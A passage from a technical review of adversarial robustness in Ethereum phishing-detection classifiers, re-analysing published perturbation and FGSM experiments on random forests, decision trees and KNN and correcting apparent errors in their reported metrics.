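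Another approach is to train forests whose robustness is easy to check. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues require thresholds on the same feature in different trees to differ by more than twice the largest change an attacker can make. No allowed change to a feature can then cross thresholds in more than one tree, so a program can check each tree separately and combine the results, all within seconds. This restriction reduces accuracy somewhat. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) extends the idea to boosted trees, such as those LightGBM produces, and confirms that checking ordinary ensembles becomes impractical as they grow.

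These methods start from one known transaction. In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) instead search the whole input space. They estimate how many of its regions contain inputs for which changing only certain chosen features can substantially change the model's output. For a phishing detector, these features could be the timestamp and block number. They tested ensembles of 10 to 100 trees. But the count gives regions with no real payments the same weight as regions with many, so a high count wouldn't necessarily mean that many real payments are at risk.

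### Exact distances for nearest neighbours

When k is 1, the label can't change if the payment moves less than half the difference between its distance to the nearest example of another class and its distance to the nearest example of the predicted class. This follows from a theorem in *Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning* (2026), applied to ordinary straight-line distance. For the invented payment in raw seconds, half the difference is (90,000 − 3,600) / 2 = 43,200 seconds, or 12 hours. After rescaling, it is 0.30, equal to about three ether or 110 days.

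*Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) computes the exact size of the smallest change that flips a prediction. Each stored example has a cell of points that are closer to it than to any other example, and the smallest change is the distance from the input to the nearest cell with a different label. For k = 1, this can be computed in polynomial time, unlike the same problem for forests. The smallest change need not point straight towards a stored example. On handwritten digits, attacks that moved straight towards the nearest example of another class needed an average change of 1.851, compared with a true minimum of 1.491.

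The smallest change that flips the classification is harder to find for larger values of k, because the attacker has to outvote several neighbours and the number of possible groups of neighbours grows quickly. On images of the digits 0 and 8, Wang, Liu and colleagues bounded the average minimum change between 2.268 and 2.494 for k = 1, but only between 2.183 and 3.786 for k = 9. More neighbours may well make the classifier more robust, but these results don't prove it because the two ranges overlap.

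In *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017) call the minimal distance needed to change a prediction the robustness radius. They prove that if k stays fixed while the dataset grows, this radius shrinks to zero wherever both labels occur among similar inputs, because some example of the other class will eventually lie very close by. This could easily happen on a ledger, where a phishing payment can look like an ordinary one. If k grows at least as fast as √(dn log n), for n examples with d features, robustness approaches that of the classifier with the best possible ordinary accuracy. Leaving out the constant factor, 20,000 transactions with eight features would need about 1,260 neighbours, and Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri consider such values too high for practical use.

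Neither decision trees nor nearest-neighbour classifiers are always more robust. In *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019) computed the exact distance to the smallest change that flips a prediction, for both classifiers on nine datasets with features rescaled to 0–1. The average distance was larger for the single tree on seven datasets and for KNN with k = 1 on the other two. On diabetes records, the averages were 0.085 for the tree and 0.035 for KNN. An older heuristic attack on the same tree found an average of 0.237, nearly three times the true minimum.

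## Experiments that change one kind of feature at a time

The main measurements for Ethereum transactions come from a simpler test than searching for the minimal evasion distance. Alghuried and colleagues train a classifier, change one kind of feature throughout the test data, and compare the scores before and after. They call most of these attacks untargeted, meaning the changes aren't meant to produce any particular wrong label.

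The 2025 paper tests a random forest, a decision tree and KNN on both Eth-PSD and the Al-Emari set. It extends *Simple Perturbations Subvert Ethereum Phishing Transactions Detection* (2024), a conference paper from the same group, and repeats its Eth-PSD results, so the two papers amount to one experiment, not a replication. The 2024 paper is still useful because it gives many accuracies to two more digits. The 2025 paper sometimes truncates them instead of rounding, so 98.82% becomes 0.98.

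### Time, value and address on Eth-PSD

Each cell in the table gives accuracy, then phishing recall, on Eth-PSD with every test transaction changed. The two value rows correct an apparent mistake in the published table, as explained below.

| Change | Random forest | Decision tree | KNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (time tests) | 0.98 / 1.00 | 0.98 / 1.00 | 0.94 / 1.00 |
| Time, 5 minutes later | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.93 / 0.96 |
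| Time, 1 hour later | 0.97 / 0.94 | 0.96 / 0.94 | 0.89 / 0.84 |
| Time, 24 hours later | 0.95 / 0.86 | 0.94 / 0.88 | 0.83 / 0.62 |
| Value, proportional | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.98 / 1.00 | 0.96 / 0.98 |
| Value, uniform | 0.69 / 0.02 | 0.69 / 0.02 | 0.96 / 0.98 |
| Sender address | 0.87 / 0.60 | 0.92 / 0.79 | 0.85 / 0.67 |
| Receiver address | 0.84 / 0.51 | 0.93 / 0.83 | 0.93 / 0.93 |

Scores on unaltered data vary a little between tests. The forest's accuracy is 0.98 or 0.99 and KNN's is 0.94 or 0.96.

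A 24-hour shift lowers the forest's accuracy from 0.98 to 0.95, the tree's from 0.98 to 0.94 and KNN's from 0.94 to 0.83. The forest's recall falls from 1.00 to 0.86, so it misses about 1,050 of the 7,483 phishing transactions, while KNN misses about 2,840. For both models, accuracy falls much less than recall because two thirds of the transactions are benign, and both classify those slightly better after the shift.

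Shifting timestamps by one day, about 0.14% of the two years the data covers, reduces KNN's recall by more than a third, so the model must depend on very close matches in time. The duplicated phishing records probably contribute to this drop, since a test transaction with an exact copy in the training data loses that match as soon as its timestamp changes.

The published table also gives a count of phishing transactions in each row, and for the forest it is 7,974 at every shift from five minutes to a day. This can't be the number the forest flagged, because its recall of 0.86 and precision of 0.98 at 24 hours imply about 6,570 flags. The recall and accuracy figures agree with each other, so they are safer to use than the counts.

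*Learning-Based Ethereum Phishing Detection* (Alghuried, 2024), a dissertation proposal, reports that time changes cut the forest's accuracy from 98% to 84%. The 84% figure doesn't match the proposal's own results for either dataset. The forest's accuracy never falls below 95% after time shifts on Eth-PSD, and it falls to 80.25% after time changes on the Al-Emari set. The forest does score 84% after changes to the receiver address, so the figure probably comes from that test.

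For the value tests, Alghuried and colleagues used two kinds of change, which they call proportional and uniform. The proportional change had almost no effect. The forest flagged 7,659 transactions instead of 7,669. After the uniform change, the accuracy of both tree models dropped to 0.69. Labeling every transaction in Eth-PSD benign would give an accuracy of 0.68, and the forest nearly did that, flagging only 119 of 23,472 transactions.

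The published table seems to contradict this because its two class columns are almost certainly swapped. As printed, the forest has a phishing recall of 1.00 and a benign recall of 0.02, which would mean that it flags nearly everything and has an accuracy of about 33%. With the labels exchanged, its precision for phishing is 0.96, so about 114 of its 119 flags are correct. Those 114 are 1.5% of the phishing transactions, which rounds to the printed recall of 0.02, and the accuracy works out at 68.6%.

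The decision tree flagged 178 transactions, about 134 of them correctly, for a recall of 1.8%. In their text, Alghuried and colleagues give this recall as "just 0.01%", which would mean less than one correctly flagged transaction.

It is also unclear what the uniform change was. They describe it as adding a fixed percentage to each transaction's value, and the proportional change as a random percentage of the original value. The table's caption mentions 1%, which Alghuried repeats without defining. If the uniform change multiplied every value by 1.01, it is hard to see why it would badly degrade two models that the proportional change barely affected.

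It may have added the same amount to every transaction, such as 1% of the average or the largest value. Many contract calls transfer no ether, so any percentage change leaves their value at zero. Adding a constant would raise that value above zero, and a tree with a threshold just above zero would then send the transaction down the other branch.

If the largest transfer in the data were 10,000 ether, 1% of it would be 100 ether, which is fifty times a two-ether payment. So the fall to 0.69 is not good evidence that changing a payment by 1% defeats a detector.

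In the address tests, Alghuried and colleagues replaced either the sender or the receiver with another address drawn at random from the dataset, in 5,000, 10,000 and all 23,472 transactions. The partial runs add little, because their results are almost exactly what a mixture of changed and unchanged transactions would produce. Changing every sender lowers the forest's recall by 40 percentage points, so changing 5,000 of them, or 21%, should lower it by about nine points, which matches the reported recall of 0.91.

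The forest was affected most in these tests, and it missed nearly half of the phishing transactions when the receivers changed. Alghuried and colleagues name KNN as the most affected model, but in their tables KNN's accuracy fell by nine points when the senders changed and one point when the receivers changed, while the forest's fell by 12 and 15.

This test is also less severe than a switch to a new address, because the replacements come from the dataset and some phishing transactions will receive another phisher's address.

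### The recurring accuracy of 0.80 on the Al-Emari set

The test portion of the Al-Emari set has 14,250 transactions, of which 11,431 are benign, 2,189 are scams, 629 are phishing and one is a fake ICO. Each cell in the next table gives the accuracy after the change, followed by phishing recall before and after the change.

| Features changed | Random forest | Decision tree | KNN |
|---|---|---|---|
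| Both addresses | 0.80; 0.74 → 0.00 | 0.80; 0.74 → 0.00 | 0.80; 0.76 → 0.00 |
| Value | 0.79; 0.56 → 0.27 | 0.79; 0.59 → 0.31 | 0.90; 0.51 → 0.39 |
| Gas limit | 0.90; 0.56 → 0.45 | 0.84; 0.59 → 0.54 | 0.89; 0.51 → 0.47 |
| Gas price | 0.91; 0.56 → 0.48 | 0.88; 0.59 → 0.51 | 0.89; 0.51 → 0.43 |
| Value, gas limit and gas price | 0.78; 0.56 → 0.19 | 0.71; 0.59 → 0.29 | 0.86; 0.51 → 0.31 |
| Timestamp | 0.80; 0.91 → 0.00 | 0.80; 0.91 → 0.00 | 0.80; 0.87 → 0.00 |
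| Block number | 0.95; 0.91 → 0.19 | 0.95; 0.91 → 0.19 | 0.94; 0.87 → 0.20 |
| Timestamp and block number | 0.80; 0.91 → 0.00 | 0.80; 0.91 → 0.00 | 0.80; 0.87 → 0.00 |
| All features | 0.95; 0.96 → 0.33 | 0.91; 0.97 → 0.15 | accuracy unchanged |

An accuracy of 0.80 recurs in the results. For the address test, *Simple Perturbations Subvert Ethereum Phishing Transactions Detection* reports it more exactly as 80.22% for all three models, which equals the benign share of the test data (11,431 / 14,250). Recall was 1.00 for benign transactions and zero for phishing and scams, so all three models classified every transaction as benign. Here, a drop in accuracy from 0.97 to 0.80 means that the models no longer detected any phishing or scams.

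The timestamp results have the same explanation. In the 2024 paper, accuracy for the time features is 80.25% for the two tree models and 80.26% for KNN, only about five more correct decisions than the majority baseline. The published precision for phishing after the timestamp change is 1.00, but it is based on only two or three flagged transactions.

Changing the value also left the tree models with an accuracy of 0.79, but for a different reason. The forest still correctly labelled 60% of the scams and 27% of the phishing transactions, but its accuracy fell because it misclassified 13% of the benign transactions, or nearly 1,500. When all three financial features changed, the tree's accuracy was 0.71, well below what it would have scored by labelling every transaction benign.

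In the all-feature test, by contrast, the forest still had an accuracy of 0.95 even though its phishing recall fell from 0.96 to 0.33. Phishing makes up only 4.4% of the test data, so missing another 63% of it lowers accuracy by less than three points.

Before any change, the forest's phishing recall is 0.96 in the all-feature test, 0.91 in the time tests, 0.74 in the address test and 0.56 in the financial tests. A single model would have the same starting recall each time on the same test data, so Alghuried and colleagues probably trained a separate model on each group of features. That would also explain why changing all the features reduced the forest's performance less than changing only the addresses.

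A model trained only on addresses has no useful input when random strings replace all of them, so it will almost inevitably fail. Likewise, a model with only the timestamp and block number will do badly when its timestamps move far enough from those in the training data. A detector that combined these features with others might keep much of its recall. The zeros show how badly a detector can fail if it depends on one changeable group of features, but they don't give the failure rate of a detector that uses all the features.

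In the time results, every published score for the forest matches the tree's to two decimals after each of the three changes. This is unsurprising where both models label nearly everything benign, but less so in the block-number test, where both have a phishing precision of 0.46 and a recall of 0.19. Two tree-based models with only two features could learn almost the same rules, but a copying error is also possible.

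### The later tests on Eth-PSD

Alghuried and Mohaisen ran similar tests for their NDSS paper, using a decision tree and KNN on Eth-PSD. They averaged the results over five-fold cross-validation. One baseline model used the sender address, block number, timestamp and input data. The other used value instead of input data and was the baseline only for the value test.

| Feature changed | KNN accuracy | KNN precision | KNN recall | Tree accuracy | Tree precision | Tree recall |
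|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, model with input data | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| None, model with value | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Timestamp | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Sender address | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Input data | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Value | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

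Scrambling the timestamps nearly halved KNN's recall but lowered the tree's by only five points. The block number stayed the same, so the tree could still use it to estimate when each transaction took place. KNN also had the block number, but its distance calculation includes every feature, so the scrambled timestamps still affected its predictions.

To change the sender, Alghuried and Mohaisen hashed each original address together with a fixed extra string and the transaction's position in the data, which gave every transaction a new sender. This did little harm, with KNN keeping a recall of 0.92 and the tree 0.91, although none of the new addresses had appeared in the training data. On the Al-Emari set, unseen addresses had reduced recall to zero. This may be because the models in that test used only addresses, while these had three other features, but the datasets and encodings also differ.

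Alghuried and Mohaisen changed the input data by lengthening the field, inserting byte patterns associated with known contract vulnerabilities, and randomising values. They changed the transaction value by adding random fractions and imitating the distribution of legitimate amounts. All ten published scores, five for each algorithm, are the same in the input data row as in the transaction value row, even though the experiments changed different features and tested models with different inputs.

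The two rows are very unlikely to match by coincidence. One is probably a copy of the other, so one test's real result is missing, and it isn't clear which. The dissertation proposal from November 2024 contains the same duplicate, so the error went uncorrected through more than a year of revisions. Input data has a correlation of 0.62 with the phishing label, while value has a correlation of −0.01, which suggests that the scores belong to the input test. But they could also belong to the value test, because correlation measures only linear relationships and the uniform value change in the other paper wiped out the recall of both tree models.

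The duplicated scores have a second problem. KNN's accuracy stays at 0.94 while its recall falls to 0.32, and that combination is impossible if a third of the transactions are phishing. Let p be the phishing share, A the accuracy, P the precision and R the recall. All errors are either missed phishing transactions or false alarms, so:

1 − A = p × [(1 − R) + R(1 − P)/P]

For the duplicated KNN scores, this gives 0.06 = p × (0.68 + 0.196), so p is about 7%. For the timestamp test, p is 33%, which matches the balanced version of Eth-PSD used elsewhere in the paper. Before its creators duplicated phishing records, the dataset had 5,448 phishing records among 84,664, or 6.4%. The input and value scores therefore probably come from a version without the duplicates, and the baselines beside them from the version with duplicates.

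Some of the apparent damage would then come from the change of data. Alghuried and Mohaisen report that leaving out the duplicates lowers F1 by about 18% even without an attack. If that holds for KNN, its F1 before the attack would be roughly 0.76 instead of the 0.93 in the table. The fall to 0.42 would still be large, but about a third smaller than the drop in the table.

The tree's scores in the duplicated rows imply a phishing share of about 18%, which matches neither version of the data. The scores are also inconsistent with each other, since a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.60 give an F1 of 0.73, not the published 0.58. Averaging over five test parts could produce such a gap if recall were near 1 in some parts and near 0 in others, but Alghuried and Mohaisen describe the variation between parts as low. The timestamp and sender results don't have these problems and are the more reliable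 half of the table.

### The limits of random changes

The experiments in both papers generally change the whole test set, including benign transactions. An offender can't control other people's payments, so a measurement of evasion shouldn't include changes to them, but those changes can account for most of the main reported result.

Changing all three financial features in the Al-Emari set lowered the decision tree's accuracy from 0.91 to 0.71. Its recall on benign transactions fell from 0.95 to 0.77, which added about 2,060 errors. It also made about 760 more errors on phishing and scam transactions. Nearly three quarters of the lost accuracy therefore came from benign transactions, which the offender could not have changed.

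Phishing recall avoids this problem because it counts only phishing transactions, so it is the better figure to take from these experiments. Precision also counts false alarms, so it depends on what happened to the benign transactions.

Another gap is that Alghuried and colleagues describe broad, random perturbations for the Al-Emari set but don't give their size. A timestamp that moves by an hour and one that moves by ten years would count as the same kind of attack, though the longer shift would be much harder for an offender to make. The time shifts on Eth-PSD have stated lengths, so a reader can judge whether an offender could wait that long.

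Tests that use random changes are also a poor guide to how often an attacker who chooses changes deliberately would succeed. Suppose that 5% of the values an attacker could pick for each phishing payment would lead to a benign label. A test that tries one random value per payment would measure a 5% evasion rate. For the same classifier, a test that tries 50 independent random values per payment and counts a success if any of them works would measure a rate of 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

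*Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) assigns a cost to each change an attacker could make to a phishing website, then uses a directed search to find the lowest-cost combination that gets a detected site past the classifier. With the full set of features, the median cost was 2, and it was similar across types of model. More than 80% of the lowest-cost successful evasions relied mainly on three low-cost features. A test that spread random changes over all the features would mostly alter ones that matter little, and could make such a detector look considerably safer than it is.

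## Attacks aimed at a chosen class, and how the algorithms compare

An offender wants the classifier to output one particular label, which for a phisher is "benign". Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023) call an attack with such an aim targeted in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*.

Alghuried and colleagues use "targeted" in a slightly different sense, to mean attacks on the transactions of a chosen class. They ran two kinds on the Al-Emari set, one using hand-written rules and the other using the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM). For all three algorithms, the scores before the two attacks match, so both attacks were probably run on the same trained models.

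### Attacks that follow rules

Alghuried and colleagues changed different features for each class. For the benign class, they created artificial transactions by slightly adjusting the value and timestamp, to see whether the models would still label them benign. They gave phishing transactions a different value and replaced the sender and receiver addresses with random hexadecimal strings. For scams, they changed the gas limit and gas price. They don't give the size of any of these changes.

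The published drops in accuracy look severe. Phishing accuracy falls from 0.96 to 0.01 for the random forest and the decision tree, and from 0.41 to 0.02 for KNN. Scam accuracy falls from 0.99 to 0.14 for the forest, from 0.98 to 0.14 for the tree, and from 0.67 to 0.07 for KNN. The forest's benign accuracy falls less, from 1.00 to 0.84.

However, the "after" figures aren't accuracies. The same table gives the number of transactions that each model put in each class after the attack, and the test set has 14,250 transactions. Dividing one by the other gives:

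| Label given after the attack | Random forest | Decision tree | KNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 12,026 (84.39%) | 12,063 (84.65%) | 12,861 (90.25%) |
| Phishing | 187 (1.31%) | 168 (1.18%) | 306 (2.15%) |
| Scam | 2,033 (14.27%) | 2,018 (14.16%) | 1,083 (7.60%) |

All nine percentages match the accuracies in *Simple Perturbations Subvert Ethereum Phishing Transactions Detection* to two decimal places. Each percentage is the share of predictions assigned to one class. A perfect classifier would score only 4.4% for phishing on this measure, because 629 of the 14,250 transactions are phishing.

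The "before" figures, by contrast, are ordinary recall. The forest's 96.34% for phishing is 606 out of 629. The 0.96 and 0.01 in the published fall therefore measure two different quantities.

The real recall after the attack can be calculated from another part of the table, which lists the number of transactions in each class given each wrong label. The forest labelled 325 phishing transactions benign and 117 as scams, which leaves 187 correct out of 629, or 0.30. The table below applies the same calculation to the other results. Alghuried and colleagues published the counts but did not report these recall values.

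| | Random forest | Decision tree | KNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing recall | 0.96 → 0.30 | 0.97 → 0.25 | 0.41 → 0.37 |
| Scam recall | 0.99 → 0.87 | 0.99 → 0.85 | 0.67 → 0.44 |
| Phishing labelled benign after the attack | 325 (52%) | 325 (52%) | 372 (59%) |
| Scams labelled benign after the attack | 274 (13%) | 311 (14%) | 1,214 (55%) |

The reconstructed counts closely match the published totals. For KNN, 230 correctly labelled phishing transactions, 60 benign transactions mislabelled as phishing and 16 scams mislabelled as phishing add up to 306, the published number of phishing labels. The phishing totals for the other two models also match exactly, and every other total is within four transactions of the published figure.

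The attack is still serious by these figures. The forest lost about two thirds of its phishing recall and the tree about three quarters, and both labelled just over half of the phishing transactions as benign. But both models kept most of their recall for scams, which the published figures of 0.14 do not show.

KNN's results change most in the reconstruction. Its correct phishing detections fell from 261 to 230 under attack, which Alghuried and colleagues describe as a near-total failure. KNN was already poor at detecting phishing, and the attack made it only slightly worse. The attack had a larger effect on scams, where KNN lost about a third of its recall.

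The forest mislabelled only five of the 11,431 benign transactions. It labelled 0.84 of all transactions benign, more than the true share of 0.80, because it also gave that label to 599 phishing and scam transactions.

The counts for each model also add up to the size of the test set, give or take four, so the three class attacks probably ran together on one altered copy of the data, though the paper describes them separately.

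### How FGSM works

FGSM uses the model itself to decide which way to move each feature. The formula is:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

x is the original transaction, y is its true label, J is the loss and θ is the model's parameters. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the slope of the loss for each feature, and the sign function keeps only the slope's sign (positive, negative or zero). Each feature then moves by ε in the direction that raises the loss.

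Suppose a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, uses only a payment's value v and time t, both rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. It computes the probability of phishing as 1/(1 + e^−z), where z = 4t − 6v. A phishing payment with v = 0.20 and t = 0.40 has z = 0.4 and a probability of 0.60. The threshold is 0.5, so the model labels the payment as phishing.

For a phishing payment, the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. Its slope is about +2.4 for value and −1.6 for time, so FGSM raises the value and lowers the time. With ε = 0.05, the payment moves to v = 0.25 and t = 0.35. Now z is −0.1 and the probability is 0.48, so the label changes to benign.

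If the data covers one year and values up to 10 ether, this change adds a feasible half an ether but also moves the payment 18 days earlier, which is impossible. With only the increase in value, the probability is 0.52 and the model still flags the payment. Plain FGSM ignores the rules of the ledger, like the unconstrained attacks on loan and botnet data described earlier.

The formula also uses the same ε for every feature, so its effect depends heavily on each feature's scale. In *Foe for Fraud*, Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied FGSM with ε = 2.2 to a logistic regression that detects credit card fraud. In their printed example, the time of a payment moves by 2.2 seconds and its amount drops from 19.73 to 17.53. The other 28 features, which are anonymised combinations of the original data, also move by 2.2 each. That change is trivial for the time but large for the anonymised features,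 whose values mostly lie between −4 and 3. The difference comes from the features' scale and not, as Fok and colleagues suggest, from the attack targeting the abstract features.

Recall in that experiment fell from 0.92 to 0.56 and then stayed there however large ε became. This is odd for a logistic regression, because a larger step in the right direction always lowers the fraud score further. A likely explanation is that when the model is almost certain a payment is fraudulent, the computed slope can round to exactly zero, and FGSM then leaves the payment unchanged. If so, the plateau reflects a limit of the attack, and the model may be weaker than a recall of 0.56 suggests.

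### Attacking a model that has no gradient

A decision tree's output is constant between thresholds and jumps at each one, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. The same is true of a forest's vote. Applied literally, the formula would leave x unchanged.

Ordinary KNN doesn't have a usable gradient either, because its output changes only when one stored example replaces another among the nearest *k*. *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (2020) notes that most existing attacks therefore can't be applied to KNN.

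The scores of all three models changed under FGSM, so Alghuried and colleagues must have used some substitute or approximation. They don't name it or state ε.

The usual solution is a surrogate, a second model that has a gradient. The attacker trains it on similar data or on the target's outputs, runs FGSM on it and gives the altered inputs to the target. If the target misclassifies them too, the attack has transferred. The invented logistic regression could serve as a surrogate for the small decision tree described earlier, which labels any payment above 2.00 ether benign. FGSM raised the payment from 2.0 to 2.5 ether, so the tree would also label it benign. But if the logistic regression had learned a slope of the opposite sign for value, FGSM would have lowered the payment to 1.5 ether and the tree would still have flagged it.

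Attacks can transfer well between very different models. Fok and colleagues found that 34 of the 36 altered frauds that had fooled their logistic regression also fooled a random forest trained on the same data. They report this as a transfer rate of 94%, which covers only the frauds on which the attack had already worked once. The logistic regression originally caught about 90 frauds in the test set, and about 38% of those fooled both models after being altered.

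In *The Feature-Space Illusion*, Frankart, Simonetto and Cordy (2026) attacked seven graph neural networks trained on Ethereum data and found only limited transfer of the attacks between architectures.

For KNN, the attacker can build a surrogate that imitates the neighbours' votes. *AdvKnn* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2019) trains a small neural network to reproduce the share of the *k* nearest neighbours that belongs to each class, then computes the gradient through that network. On images of handwritten digits, plain FGSM reduced KNN's accuracy from 98.98% to 44.48%, and FGSM through the surrogate reduced it to 15.28%.

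Their KNN compared features from inside an image-recognition network, not columns in a table, so the numbers don't apply to transactions. But the comparison shows how much the approximation matters, since the same classifier under the same basic attack kept either 44% or 15% of its accuracy, depending on where the gradient came from. Alghuried and colleagues cite this work in their literature review but don't say whether they used the method.

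Better approximate attacks can also find smaller changes to the input. The gradient-based attack in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* outperforms an earlier one when k, the number of neighbors, is greater than 1, and it takes less than 1% of the running time.

### What FGSM did to the Ethereum classifiers

Alghuried and colleagues applied FGSM to value, gas limit, gas price and timestamp. The table uses figures from *Simple Perturbations Subvert Ethereum Phishing Transactions Detection* where that paper gives more exact ones. The per-class figures here are recalls, unlike those for the rule-based attacks.

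| Class attacked | Random forest | Decision tree | KNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | accuracy 99.75% → 94.62%; benign recall 99.95% | accuracy 99.64% → 9.54%; benign recall 0.02 | accuracy 90.15% → 80.22%; benign recall 100% |
| Phishing | phishing recall 96.34% → 47.69% | accuracy 10.22%; phishing recall 0.75 | phishing recall zero |
| Scam | accuracy 81.75%; scam recall 99.50% → 76.70% | accuracy 9.71%; scam recall 0.30 | scam recall zero |

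KNN's accuracy of 80.22% again equals the majority baseline, so it labelled every transaction benign. This gave it perfect benign recall, but every illicit transaction evaded detection.

The tree failed in the opposite direction. It labelled only 2% of benign transactions correctly and flagged the rest, roughly 11,200, as illicit. Lunghi and colleagues distinguish attacks on a system's integrity, which cause missed detections, from attacks on its availability, which cause enough false alarms to make it unusable. The tree's failure is mostly of the second kind, since it still labelled 75% of phishing transactions correctly, more than the forest did.

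All three attacks appear to have changed the whole test set. KNN lost its phishing and scam detection even in the attack on the benign class. Because KNN classifies each transaction separately, changing only the benign ones could not have had that effect. The tree's recalls also suggest this. Its benign recall of 0.02, phishing recall of 0.75 and scam recall of 0.30 were each reported for a different attack. If a single attack had produced all three, overall accuracy would have been 9.5%, and the tree's actual accuracy was between 9.5% and 10.2% in every attack.

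The forest's result in the scam attack is similar in this respect. It made about 2,600 errors, of which 510 were on scams and at most 629 could be on phishing, so at least 1,460 must have been on benign transactions. Its accuracy was therefore barely above the majority baseline, even though it still detected more than three quarters of the scams.

Without ε, a reader can't tell whether FGSM made changes of minutes or years, or whether it moved timestamps backwards. It is also unclear whether the three algorithms faced equally strong attacks. If the surrogate resembled the tree more than the forest, the tree would look weaker for that reason alone. The forest's phishing recall of 0.48 is probably an upper limit on what it would keep against a stronger attacker with the same freedom to change features, because FGSM takes only one step from one gradient and a search designed for forests could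 do more damage.

### Whether the random forest is the most resistant

Alghuried and colleagues conclude that the random forest resists attacks better than the decision tree and KNN. The next table compares recall after the attack as a check on this conclusion. It includes results from the earlier experiments, with the corrections already explained, and the reconstructed figures for the rule-based attacks. Recall is for phishing except in the two rows marked as scams.

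| Attack | Random forest | Decision tree | KNN | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24-hour delay, Eth-PSD | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.62 | Tree |
| Uniform value change, Eth-PSD | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.98 | KNN |
| Different sender, Eth-PSD | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.67 | Tree |
| Different receiver, Eth-PSD | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.93 | KNN |
| Value, gas limit and gas price, Al-Emari | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.31 | KNN |
| Rule-based, Al-Emari | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.37 | KNN |
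| Rule-based, scams, Al-Emari | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.44 | Forest |
| FGSM, Al-Emari | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0 | Tree |
| FGSM, scams, Al-Emari | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0 | Forest |

The forest leads only in the two scam rows, and it comes last or joint last in four of the seven phishing rows. KNN had lower recall before the attack on some tests, but dividing each score by the model's pre-attack recall does not change which model leads in any row.

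This selection somewhat understates the forest's performance. The forest is about two percentage points ahead of the tree after delays of 15 and 30 minutes, and well ahead after random changes to every feature, a test for which KNN's recall isn't published. The tree leads under FGSM, but it also raises thousands of false alarms. The forest clearly has the highest overall accuracy of the three under FGSM, which is probably the basis for the paper's conclusion.

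The evidence doesn't support a general ranking. KNN withstands the uniform value change that reduces both tree models' phishing recall to almost zero, but it fails completely under FGSM. The tree is more robust than the forest when addresses change, although voting should make a forest more stable. A defender who expects offenders to change addresses would draw different conclusions from the table than one who expects them to change timing.

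Alghuried and colleagues also do not report repeated training runs or margins of error, so small gaps such as 0.86 against 0.88 may be due to chance.

Alghuried and Mohaisen are more cautious, finding in their work on unaltered data that the choice of features matters more than the choice of algorithm. A tree and KNN using the sender, block number, timestamp and input data had AUCs of 0.98 and 0.97. They report the same trends in preliminary checks with a support vector machine and a simple neural network, but give no scores for either.

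### Boosted trees and neural networks

Recent comparisons on blockchain data cover more algorithms but mostly leave out attacks. *StableAML* (2026) compares random forests, boosted trees and several kinds of neural network at detecting suspicious wallets that use stablecoins, tokens designed to hold a steady price. Recall was 0.971 for the random forest, 0.974 for LightGBM and 0.976 for XGBoost, another implementation of boosted trees. These differences are tiny compared with the effect of the attacks above on a single model, so they are a weak basis for choosing an algorithm if evasion is a concern.

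*Modeling Decisions in Blockchain Analytics* (2026) finds that XGBoost predicts better and runs about 100 times faster than models that read an Ethereum account's transactions as a sequence. It leaves for later work the question of offenders who adapt, for instance by adding random delays.

The closest test of boosted trees under attack concerns phishing websites. In *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, XGBoost had an AUC of 0.995 on unaltered data but was about as easy to evade as the simpler models. Stricter rules on which features an attacker could change helped more than the choice of algorithm. By blocking some changes completely, they made evasion impossible for 17 to 19% of the sites classified by tree ensembles with one reduced set of features. For the remaining sites, the median evasion cost was still only 2.

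Graph neural networks have been tested more directly on financial data, but those tests do not fit the format of the table above. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) changes who pays whom and keeps amounts and timestamps fixed, the reverse of most attacks in this section. Frankart and colleagues build valid Ethereum transactions instead of editing features. Their attack succeeded 78.4% of the time against GATv2, while GraphSAGE resisted 85.2% of attacks. Both are graph neural networks, so knowing a detector's general model type would not be enough to predict its robustness.

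## How flaws in the datasets affect robustness results

A classifier can fail under attack because an offender has hidden something about the crime, or because a tester has changed a feature that separates the classes only because of how the data were collected. The scores can look the same in both cases. Suppose a researcher gathers phishing payments from June 2018 and benign payments from 2017. A decision tree can separate them with one test on the date. If a tester then changes the dates of the phishing payments to a year earlier, recall falls from 1.00 to zero and the tree seems extremely fragile. But the tree had only learned when the phishing examples took place, so it would flag every payment made in 2019, including benign ones.

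Suppose another tree flags accounts that pass on all the money they receive within an hour. An offender can evade this tree too by waiting a day, but that means giving up the speed the crime partly relied on.

To separate the effect of an attack from the effect of a dataset flaw, a tester needs to score the classifier on unaltered payments that don't share the flaw, such as later ones. If recall is 0.99 on a random test sample, 0.40 on later payments and 0.35 on those later payments after an attack, the attack accounts for only five of the 64 percentage points lost. Alghuried and colleagues don't report a score on unaltered payments without the flaw for their Ethereum classifiers.

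If a model relies on an accidental pattern in its dataset, an offender could still exploit that weakness. The remedy is better data, and a defence designed against attackers may do little to help.

### When the date gives away the label

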